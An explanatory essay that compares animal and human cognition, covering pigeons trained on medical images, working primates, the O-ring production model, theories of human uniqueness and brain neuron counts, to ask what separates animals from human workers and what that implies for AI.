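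Pathologists also spend part of their work sorting things by appearance. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) showed pigeons images of breast tissue on a touchscreen. The birds got food for pecking the correct one of two coloured buttons, one for cancer and one for benign tissue. Their accuracy rose from 50 percent, which is chance, to about 85 percent after 15 days of training at 144 trials a day. The birds then got 85 percent of new images right, compared with 87 percent of familiar ones, so they had learned something about what cancer looks like and hadn't just memorised the answers.

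The team also pooled the votes of four birds that had trained on single-colour versions of the images. The pooled votes scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the individual birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85. But the birds had already received feedback on all 48 test images, so the 0.99 doesn't measure how well a flock would do on a new patient.

Mammograms were harder. Another group of pigeons learned to spot tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, but their accuracy fell from 84 percent on familiar images to 72 percent on new ones over the last four days of testing. Four birds also trained for 80 days to tell malignant lumps from benign ones, which even trained radiologists find difficult. On new images they scored 50 percent on the first day and 44 percent over the next four, so any success in training came from memorizing the images. Pigeons may do better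 with other scans. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, Qadri and colleagues (2026) trained pigeons to find lung nodules in CT scans, and the birds also responded correctly to new scans.

Levenson and colleagues think pigeons are unlikely to help diagnose patients. They suggest giving the birds the smaller job of testing whether new displays or file formats make medical images harder to read, since clinicians who could do this are expensive and hard to find. For example, when the team compressed images to 4 percent of their original size, the birds' accuracy fell from 94 to 73 percent, then rose to 90 percent after more training.

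The experiment also shows how much help a working animal needs. People chose the images, cropped them and built the feeding machine. They kept the pigeons at 85 percent of normal weight so the birds would work for food, and during training they rewarded correct answers immediately with a pellet. A human trainee will work all month for a salary. She may need years of practice to become a good pathologist, but someone can tell her in one sentence to look for calcium today instead of tumours. A pigeon needs weeks of food and feedback to learn the new task.

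### Primates at work

Monkeys have hands, so they could in principle do many more jobs than pigeons. In Thailand and Malaysia, trainers teach pig-tailed macaques to climb palms and twist off ripe coconuts. Journalists often report that a good male picks 1,000 or more coconuts a day, compared with about 80 for a human climber, but the figures vary widely and their origin is unclear. Concern for the monkeys' welfare is the main threat to this work. In 2020, after the campaign group PETA published footage of chained macaques, several British shops and the American retailer Costco stopped selling some Thai coconut products.

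The best-known story of a primate with a job is an anecdote about Jack, a baboon in Uitenhage, South Africa. In the 1880s, James Wide, a railway signalman who had lost his legs in an accident, supposedly taught Jack to change the signals when a train driver whistled. Jack reportedly never made a mistake in about nine years, but the claim comes from his admirers. Even if the story is true, Jack had only learned to match a few whistle signals to a few levers, under Wide's supervision.

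Chimpanzees do almost no economic work outside entertainment and research. Dogs do far more, even though they fail some of the tests that chimpanzees pass, so the amount of work a species does is an unreliable guide to its capabilities. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them and follow their directions. A chimpanzee takes about a decade to grow up, costs a lot to keep and can maim its handler.

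| Worker | What the animal contributes | What people contribute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draught horse | Pulling power | Steering and planning | Cost of feed compared with fuel |
| Mine-detecting rat | Smell and low weight | Search plan and mine removal | Does only one step of the job |
| Detection dog | Smell | Choice of where to search | Errors linked to the handler's expectations |
| Herding dog | Speed and herding behavior | Commands | Narrow range of tasks |
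| Capsule-inspecting pigeon | Eyesight | Belt, window and food | Fear of bad publicity |
| Image-sorting pigeon | Eyesight | Choice and preparation of images | New training for each question |
| Coconut-picking macaque | Climbing and grip | Choice of trees and transport | Welfare objections |

Only some of these limits are missing capabilities. Feed prices and public opinion can also keep out an animal that does the task well.

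### Would ants work for us if we could talk to them?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that animals' inability to communicate with us matters more than the other capabilities they lack. She was responding to people who say that a very advanced AI wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. She thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we want or that we could take it by force if they did, is mostly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase off other insects or check a wall for rot, and nobody can get those services by stealing from them.

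She backs this up with a rough estimate. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and she allows $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in perhaps three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria produces less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the ants could clean the floor for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour.

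Using ants to clean the cafeteria would save less than it appears to, because ten minutes of sweeping at $35 an hour costs only about $6. Grace's case doesn't depend on this example, which she chose because ants have less of an advantage there than in pipes or on the outside of skyscrapers. But meat ants carry off a carcass because they want to eat it. They would probably take the crumbs without being offered anything in return, and then take the sugar behind the counter too. The cafeteria needs workers who will also remove the dust, which ants don't eat, and stay out of the kitchen.

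Readers of her essay raised a related objection. Even if the ants understood the offer, they would have to plan the cleaning, tell when the floor was clean enough and cope when someone moved the bin. On this view, ants fail to understand instructions for the same reason that they would fail to carry them out, so communication isn't a separate barrier. Grace accepts part of this. She says that besides language, ants may lack concepts, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. But she replies that some useful deals are very simple. If ants could understand that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

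Others objected that communication wouldn't be enough. A farmer who could talk to ants would still buy a machine if it did the same work for less, just as farmers replaced horses with machines. People also rarely trade with animals, even those that understand rewards. Instead, people own the animals, breed them for obedience and decide what the animals get.

Honeybees show that some paid work needs no communication with people. Californian almond growers rent hives each spring for around $200 a hive, and the bees pollinate the trees while collecting food for themselves. This works because the grower wants what the bees would do anyway. The further a job is from an animal's natural behavior, the more someone has to explain, train or supervise. Dogs fit Grace's argument better than bees do, since they follow human signals unusually well and do a wide range of work. So communication is probably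 a large part of why animals do so little work, but temperament and cost also matter for chimpanzees, and the obstacle for Verhave's pigeons was the owners' fear of publicity.

### Why one missing capability can be so costly

Even if animals have many of the capabilities that work requires, they are often worth only a small fraction of a human worker. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of production that helps explain why. It is named after a part of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986. *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* (2013) recounts that one minor part among the shuttle's thousands, a rubber seal called an O-ring, failed in the cold.

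Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the product. Leaving out machinery and other capital, expected output is

*Y* = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of tasks, each done by one worker, and *B* is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Each worker's *q* is the average share of the product's full value that their work preserves. If a cook ruins half the meals, her *q* is 0.5, and an excellent waiter can't restore the lost value.

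In Kremer's model, each *q* describes a different worker doing a different task. To apply the model to animals, we can instead let each *q* be one worker's level on one capability, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a job needs ten capabilities. The yes-or-no formula for the hotel cleaner was a simple version of this. If a worker has nine capabilities at 1.0 and one at 0.02, the average is about 0.90, but the product is 0.02. Output is proportional to the product, so this worker produces a fiftieth of what a fully capable one would.

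| Levels of the ten capabilities | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1.0, one at 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Eight at 1.0, two at 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.0004 |
| All ten at 0.68 | 0.68 | about 0.02 |

All three workers would be nearly worthless to an employer, but for different reasons. Raising one capability to 1.0 would make the worker in the top row fully productive, but it would raise the middle worker's output only from 0.0004 to 0.02. The worker in the bottom row is mediocre at everything, so raising one capability to 1.0 would bring its output only to about 0.03. We can't tell from low employment alone which of these workers an animal resembles. The experiments on planning, causes and other minds are disputed, so many animals could be weak in several areas at once.

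Using more animals of the same kind often doesn't help. According to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*, Kremer assumes that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. The pigeons are a partial exception, because pooling four birds' votes cancelled out some of their errors. But pooling can't help birds that are only guessing, as the pigeons were with new images of breast lumps.

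Multiplication also overstates the problem when someone else can do the weak step. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links*, an economics paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, notes that such effects are often smaller than expected because producers can substitute one thing for another. Most working animals have jobs because people do the steps the animals can't. A rat can't plan a search or read a map, so a handler does, and together they find mines faster than either would alone. But the rat is worth employing only if it saves more than it costs to train, feed and supervise, including the handler's wages.

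When cost, welfare and publicity don't explain why animals are missing from a job, their absence is evidence that they lack a capability the job requires, or aren't good enough at it. But they may lack more than one capability, and what they lack may be easy to build into a machine. For example, a monkey that can't read a price label would be useless at a supermarket checkout, however good its eyes and hands, but barcode scanners have done this part of the job since 1974.

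## What can humans do that other animals cannot?

People have to learn skills such as reading, bookkeeping, nursing and driving a van. A two-year-old child can't read price labels any more than a monkey can, and for most of human history nobody could write. Researchers have therefore looked for an earlier difference, in language, reasoning, cooperation, culture or memory, that lets a child learn these skills when a chimpanzee raised in the same house would not. Their disagreement matters for AI because one missing ability might be quicker to build than a dozen.

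### Language and sentences inside sentences

Only two entries for the care worker's visit were marked human-specific, and both were forms of language. In 2002 the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch, proposed that the distinctive core of language is recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another of the same kind. "The nurse called" fits inside "Anna thinks the nurse called", which can fit inside a still longer sentence, so a limited vocabulary yields an unlimited number of sentences. A later version of the theory reduces recursion to one operation, which joins two elements into a unit and can then join that unit to something else. In "nurses wash hands", it joins "wash" to "hands" and then joins the result to "nurses".

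Attempts to teach language to apes provide some of the best evidence for a gap between humans and other animals. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes a project that gave a bonobo and a child similar experience of speech and of a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood more than it expressed, and could tell a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water. But it had trouble when asked to hand over two foods at once.

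That request doesn't contain a sentence inside a sentence, so the bonobo may have lacked memory rather than grammar. People reach a limit too, and few can follow "The cup the aide the nurse trained washed broke" on first hearing, although it has only two levels of nesting. Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe an experiment in which people and macaques learned sequences of symbols. People grouped new sequences into nested units without prompting. Macaques did so only after extra training, and crows did at least as well as the macaques.

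Granger (2020), in *Toward the quantification of cognition*, still sees a sharp boundary between humans and other animals, and describes it using the theory of computation. Matching each opening bracket with its closing one requires a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Granger argues that other animals can handle at most the patterns that one stack allows, and that human syntax needs stacks nested within stacks. Even on this account, much of the difference is in memory.

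Recent recordings of wild apes have weakened the claim that only humans combine meanings. In *Extensive Compositionality in the Bonobo*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) analysed 700 recordings and noted about 300 features of the circumstances in which bonobos called. They found four types of combination whose meaning depended on the meanings of both calls. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues (2025) studied 16 two-call combinations in wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast. Some added two meanings together, such as feeding and resting. Another combined a call associated with resting and one associated with friendly contact, but was instead associated with building a nest.

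Both teams inferred the calls' meanings from what the apes were doing at the time. They showed that apes combine calls in pairs, which is a much more limited ability than putting one combination inside another or discussing past events.

LLMs are evidence against the idea that a learner needs grammar built in. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, point out that LLMs learn language without the specialised machinery that some linguists considered necessary. But LLMs are trained on far more words than any child hears, so children might still need some grammar built in.

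### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue against Charles Darwin's view that the human mind differs from those of other animals only in degree. In their view, many animals notice relations between things they can perceive, such as one stone being heavier than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations. An aide does this when she works out that a button on an unfamiliar bed does what a lever did on the old one. Penn and his co-authors think the same ability underlies human reasoning about causes and other minds, so its absence could explain why animals have several capabilities only in part.

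In the standard test of relational matching, an animal sees two identical shapes, then chooses between a new identical pair and a mismatched pair. None of the new shapes appeared in the first pair, so the animal has to match the relation "same" rather than look for a familiar shape. Many species fail, but chimpanzees that have learned plastic tokens for "same" and "different" can pass. They may be doing something easier, though, because a token turns an abstract relation into an object they can compare.

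But crows have passed tests of this kind without tokens, according to Cantlon and Piantadosi, and children under about four usually fail unless someone gives them a word for the relation. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, cite evidence that four-year-olds do better when the task is part of a story about causes. Some failures may therefore come from misunderstanding what the experimenter wants. Matching shapes, colours or sizes is much simpler than what the aide does with the new bed, but the basic ability isn't exclusive to humans, and humans don't have it from the start.

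### Toddlers and apes on the same 16 tasks

The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes the difference to how people cooperate. Humans share intentions, which means they form goals together, attend to the same thing and know that they are doing so. A child who watches an adult lay a table learns it as the way "we" do it, and can learn words, tools and rules in the same way. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but researchers still disagree about whether they copy each other's actions or only try to reproduce the results, according to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*.

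Tomasello and his colleagues turned part of this theory into a testable prediction, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from their group, young children should outperform apes only on social tasks until school and culture have had time to improve their other skills. Children should do better on every task if the only difference is that humans have more general intelligence.

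Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

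| Task | What the participant had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Follow a reward that moves while hidden | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Follow a hidden reward as its tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Follow a hidden reward as cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
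| Addition numbers | Choose the larger amount after some is added | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Use a rattle to find a reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Use a bump in a cover to find a reward | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Pull in a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choose the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Physical average** | | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | Copy a solution after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
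| Comprehension | Use someone's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing cups | Show someone where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Gesture where the other person can see it | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where someone else is looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Work out what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| **Social average** | | **74** | **36** | **33** |

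The averages fit the prediction well. Children and chimpanzees tie on physical tasks, and children score about twice as high on social ones. But the physical and social averages each give equal weight to three groups of tasks, and social learning is a group by itself, with only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 points to 20.

The tie on physical tasks also hides large differences. Children did better on three of the four tasks about causes. Chimpanzees caught up on average because they did so much better at pulling in food with a stick, which each participant tried only once. Without that trial, children lead on causes by about 80 percent to 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be set apart by a broader grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That would bring their results closer to Penn and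 colleagues' theory.

Critics have objected more to the comparison itself. The children had grown up in families and had been talking for about a year, and a parent sat in the room during the tests. The apes had grown up in institutions, and a member of another species tested them, sometimes through a mesh panel. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argue in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* that studies like this confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing.

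Herrmann and colleagues reply that the sanctuaries offered the richest surroundings available to captive apes, and that the apes had close contact with human carers. They add that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no evidence that the partner's species mattered. The children were also shyer than the apes around new people and objects, and boldness didn't predict social scores in either group. This is a good answer to the suggestion that strangers put the apes off, but it doesn't address upbringing, because none of the apes had spent two years with adults who pointed things out to them and praised them for copying.

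Results from other species raise doubts about what the battery measures. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which scored much like the great apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques at spatial understanding and tool use but at none of the social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Monkeys, ravens and apes may be about equally clever, or, as Schmitt and colleagues warn, tasks designed around human skills may fail to distinguish among animals that lack them.

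Other experiments have found more social understanding in chimpanzees than the battery did. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that watched a person who wrongly believed an object was still in its old place. The chimpanzees looked there in anticipation, although they knew the object had gone. Looking is weaker evidence that they understood the person's belief than acting on it would be, and a chimpanzee might expect people to return to where they last saw something without understanding belief at all. Still, apes have some understanding of other minds, and the strongest result in the battery remains the one for copying.

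### Knowledge that no individual could work out

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha ground into flour, but they lacked the local know-how to prepare it and apparently left out steps that make it safe. Both died. Joseph Henrich uses the story to argue that human success depends less on individual cleverness than on cumulative culture, knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no one could have invented it alone.

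On this account, much of what makes a worker productive was never any one person's knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues similarly argue that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the mental skills we think of as human. Comparing a trained nurse with a wild chimpanzee therefore partly means comparing thousands of years of accumulated technique with almost none.

Henrich's account is incomplete without an explanation of why our ancestors started accumulating knowledge when other apes didn't. He and others point to more faithful copying, larger social networks and a readiness to learn from successful or respected people. These are differences of degree, since chimpanzees have some version of each.

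Researchers have also tested whether animals ever learn something from others that they couldn't have worked out alone. Animals can work out much of their tool use alone. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* reports that captive chimpanzees that had seen no demonstration eventually discovered all but two of the ways to get at some food. If most individuals can reinvent a technique, a group doesn't need culture to keep it.

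In the 2024 paper *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, bees had to push one tab aside before they could push a second and reach sugar. Bees without a demonstrator never solved the puzzle. The experimenters couldn't train demonstrators either until they added a temporary reward for the first step. About a third of the bees that then watched a demonstrator learned both steps, without ever getting a reward for the first.

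van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all. To get a peanut, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None managed it in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned.

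These results rule out the claim that only humans can learn from others what they failed to discover themselves. They don't show cumulative culture, because people invented both solutions and no animal improved on them. Given more time, an animal might also have discovered a solution on its own. Chimpanzees also don't learn everything they are shown. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* describes four chimpanzees that did not start making stone flakes under any of six kinds of social learning, although four animals are too few to settle what the species can do.

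Homing pigeons come closer to improving on what earlier birds learned. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro (2017) flew pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. Over several generations, the routes home became more direct than those of birds flying alone or with a fixed partner. But a route can't get shorter than a straight line, and the pigeons couldn't use it to develop something else, as people used the wheel to make carts, mills and clocks.

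### Remembering what came first

*Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) proposes that only humans reliably remember the order of arbitrary events, and that language, planning, imitation and reasoning about causes depend on this ability. An aide treating a wound needs it too, because she could harm the patient if she remembers to clean and cover the wound but not which to do first.

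"Memory for stimulus sequences" covers 108 experiments on how well 14 species of birds and mammals tell sequences apart. In one, pigeons got food for responding to light A followed by light B, but not to AA, BB or BA. They needed about 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85 percent correct. People doing the same task passed 95 percent within 25 trials. The pigeons could easily tell the colours apart, so they must have struggled with the order.

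Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest that animals store no order at all, only a fading trace of each stimulus. Let *m* be the strength of the trace for one light, from 0 to 1. Over time *t* it changes as follows:

d*m*/d*t* = *r*ᵤₚ × (1 − *m*) while the light is on

d*m*/d*t* = −*r*ₐₒwₙ × *m* while the light is off

The two values of *r* set how fast a trace grows and fades. Suppose both are 1 and each light lasts one unit of time. After AB, the animal has a trace of 0.23 for A and 0.63 for B. Sequences that are harder to tell from AB should leave traces closer to these.

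| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| BA | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.86 | 0 | 0.89 |

So BB should be the hardest to tell from AB and AA the easiest, and experiments with animals have found that order. Across 68 data sets, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Apes seem to have the same difficulty. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023), five people learned to discriminate the sequences almost at once, while bonobos showed no precise memory for order and still hadn't learned the task after 2,400 trials.

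Reindl and colleagues object that the order of coloured lights means nothing to an animal, so they used a tube in which order had a physical effect. If the experimenter put in a ball of paper and then a reward, the paper stopped the reward from falling out of reach. In any other order, the participant was better off choosing a smaller reward elsewhere. Adults got 81 percent right when they could see the physical effect, and 69 percent when the reward came from a separate box. The difference was larger for children, at 78 percent and 52 percent. One chimpanzee learned the physical version after 324 trials.

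In a reply, *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues point out that no chimpanzee succeeded within the planned 300 trials, that the monkeys never got past training, and that people learned much faster than the one successful chimpanzee. The last point is true on average, but only 3 of the 39 adults who did the physical version met the formal standard for success within their 12 trials. Neither chimpanzee in the other version finished the test, so the experiment can't show whether physical logic helps chimpanzees. It does show that people find order harder to use when it has no obvious purpose, so the lights are a poor guide to how well animals remember events that matter to them.

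### More capacity for everything

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the cause proposed by each of these theories is actually a symptom. In their view, the cause is that humans can store more information and transfer it at a higher rate between memory, attention and learning. Their explanation doesn't require a new kind of mental operation.

Extra capacity can still produce abilities that look entirely new. A learner that can hold four items in memory at once can find the rule that AB repeats in ABAB, but one that can hold only three cannot, because it sees at most ABA. When Cantlon and Piantadosi simulated a program that searches for short rules, it found patterns only once it could remember more than four or five items. With less memory, it could only memorise the data. Analogies also involve at least four things at once, as in "glove is to hand as sock is to foot".

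Humans learn even some simple tasks much faster than other primates. Children aged three to five took an average of 203 trials to learn to pick the odd one out of three objects 90 percent of the time, compared with 2,208 for chimpanzees and 3,508 for monkeys. People can remember more than 2,500 pictures after seeing them in a single five-hour session, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

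The results from toddlers and apes are hard to reconcile with a general difference in capacity, which should help with almost everything. The children led the chimpanzees by 76 points at copying a demonstration but trailed them by 13 at following cups as they swapped places, which seems to require a lot of memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that social learning is especially demanding because the learner has to keep up with someone else. That may be right, but unless researchers can measure a task's demands in advance, they can use capacity to explain almost any pattern of success and failure. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly.

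Practice also makes it harder to compare memory across species. After a year of training, chimpanzees could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, though they did worse with six. Human adults have words for what they see and years of schooling, so their scores on memory tests partly reflect culture.

### Is the remainder narrow?

According to the argument from animals to AI, a narrow gap separates animals from human workers. "Narrow" could mean that the gap has one cause, that it affects few capabilities, or that what animals lack would be easy to build into AI. Theories of what makes humans different disagree on all three points.

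If one change made the difference, such as recursion or memory for order, it would have had broad effects. Planning, tool use, social learning and theory of mind, which were all marked partly shared in the care worker's visit, might each need the same missing element to reach a human level. Engineers would probably need to add more than that element to a machine, because computers have stored sequences perfectly since the 1940s, and programmers have used recursion since about 1960, without producing a machine that could care for anyone. An ape that gained a perfect memory for order, by contrast, would already have eyes, hands and a good deal of common sense to use it with.

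Humans may instead differ in many separate ways, including speech, patience, teaching and a desire to do things together. Cantlon and Piantadosi object to such patchwork theories because they can add a new adaptation for every new ability. The objection is fair, but evolution has had about six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees to change more than one thing. If humans do differ in many ways, engineers would face several problems, and Kremer's multiplication suggests that solving most of them might produce little useful work. But they might not have to solve each one separately. Lupyan et al. observe that as LLMs learned to produce language, they also picked up some of the abilities that researchers had considered prerequisites for learning it.

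The remaining possibility is a difference of degree that grows as knowledge accumulates. A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each generation keeps a share *s* of the skills it inherits and invents *a* new ones. The number of skills, *K*, then settles at

*K* = *a* / (1 − *s*)

If each generation of a group invents one skill and keeps half of those it inherits, the group never has more than two. If each generation keeps 90 percent, the group ends up with ten, and at 99 percent it ends up with a hundred. These groups invent at the same rate and differ only in how much they keep, but an observer comparing the group with two skills to the group with a hundred might think they had different kinds of mind.

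This possibility fits the animal evidence best. Apes, crows and even bees have shown some version of nearly every ability that researchers once thought only humans had, though usually more slowly and in simpler forms. But a pigeon that is right 85 percent of the time after 1,000 trials wouldn't meet an employer's standard. The difference between humans and other animals may have evolved in small steps and still matter a great deal for work.

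If humans differ from other animals only in degree, that would favour building larger AI systems that learn faster and giving them access to what people already know. These systems wouldn't need to repeat thousands of years of discovery, and one could gain all of another's skills by copying its files. They would still have trouble with knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, a care aide can learn from a manual how to fasten the straps of a hoist, but learns how much to steady a frightened client by doing it alongside someone who knows how.

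## How large is the step from animal brains to human brains, and what would a similar step cost in AI?

If humans differ from other apes mainly in how much they can learn and remember, a bigger brain might explain most of the difference. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, and fossil skulls show that most of the human brain's growth happened in the last three million years. Computing power grows much faster than brains did, so some forecasters think AI could make a similar advance in a few years or even months.

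### A scaled-up primate brain

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. The table gives estimates for the whole brain and for the cortex, its outer layer, which people use for perception, planning and language.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
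| Elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

The whole-brain figures come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, which also gives the elephant's cortical count. The elephant has far more neurons than we do, but 97 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Scott Alexander therefore counts only cortical neurons in *Neurons And Intelligence*, and finds that the resulting ranking matches people's intuitions about which animals are smartest.

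The cortical figures for humans and apes come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, as quoted in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. Collins, Turner and colleagues sampled 742 places in half of a chimpanzee's cortex and estimated that this half held 3.7 billion neurons (*Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, 2016). Doubling that gives 7.4 billion for the whole cortex, slightly above Herculano-Houzel's range.

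Herculano-Houzel says the human brain is "remarkable, but it is not exceptional". *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* supports this by showing that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and a normal primate balance between the cortex and the rest of the brain. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region, which is important for planning and abstract thought, holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, although many people expect it to be unusually large in humans.

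The biological change that enlarged the human brain may also have been small. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the brain is large mainly because its rapid foetal growth continues into early infancy, which required changes to only a few genetic regulators.

The figure of 86 billion is less certain than it looks. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to the brains of four men. The four counts had a standard deviation, a measure of how much they varied, of 8.1 billion. For a sample of four, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

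3.182 × 8.1 billion / √4 ≈ 13 billion

So the average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no convincing explanation for the difference. Even if the chimpanzee estimate is exactly right, humans could have from 2.2 to 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees. Estimates of the number of neurons in the human cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

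### Wiring and growth

Other researchers think neuron counts miss much of what changed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex (most of the cortex in mammals) in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. These percentages, which go back to the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, describe how much of the cortex the region takes up, so they don't directly contradict the count of 8 percent of neurons. Researchers also draw the region's boundary in different places.

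The connections between brain regions differ too. A team used brain scans of humans, chimpanzees and macaques to map how strongly each part of the brain connects to the others. BBC Science Focus' *We’ve finally discovered how your brain differs from a chimp’s* reports that the human prefrontal cortex had more connections. The team also found connection patterns unique to humans in the temporal and parietal areas, at the side and towards the back of the head, according to an abstract that the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) reproduces.

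*A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* compares how human and chimpanzee brains grow. Human pregnancies last about 38 weeks and chimpanzee pregnancies 35. In lab-grown tissue, the human cells that produce neurons spent 17.5 hours on one stage of division, while the chimpanzee cells spent 12.8 hours. Small changes in timing like these could produce many more neurons, which fits the idea of a small biological change. The new connections are harder to reconcile with a brain that simply got bigger.

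More neurons may not always make an animal cleverer. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence ambiguous even for primates, the group researchers have studied most. Guppies bred for bigger brains did better on some tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no advantage for those with more neurons.

### Two parrots and two monkeys

Comparing birds with mammals can help separate the effect of the number of neurons on intelligence from the effect of their arrangement. The ancestors of birds split from ours over 300 million years ago. Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers, while the equivalent part of a bird's brain has clusters of neurons instead. If a bird and a monkey with the same number of neurons were equally clever, that would suggest the arrangement matters less.

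AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compares two such pairs. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw have just over 3 billion neurons each, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot have about half as many. AI Impacts summarised field reports on these animals and their close relatives, removing details that would show which animals were birds, and then asked 83 people (77 online workers and a panel of six) to rate how intelligent the behaviour seemed.

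Overall, participants rated the two larger-brained animals above the two smaller-brained ones, and favoured neither birds nor monkeys. The table shows how many points higher the online workers rated the larger-brained animal in each pair.

| Behaviour | Squirrel monkey over owl monkey | Macaw over grey parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Navigation and choice of shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 |
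| Social life | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Care of young | Not measured | −0.4 |

Only the differences in tool use are too large to attribute to chance. Participants also considered tool use the best evidence of intelligence, so it counted most towards the overall result. But the project found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, and treated the lack of reports as a lack of the behaviour. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and few people have studied them in the wild.

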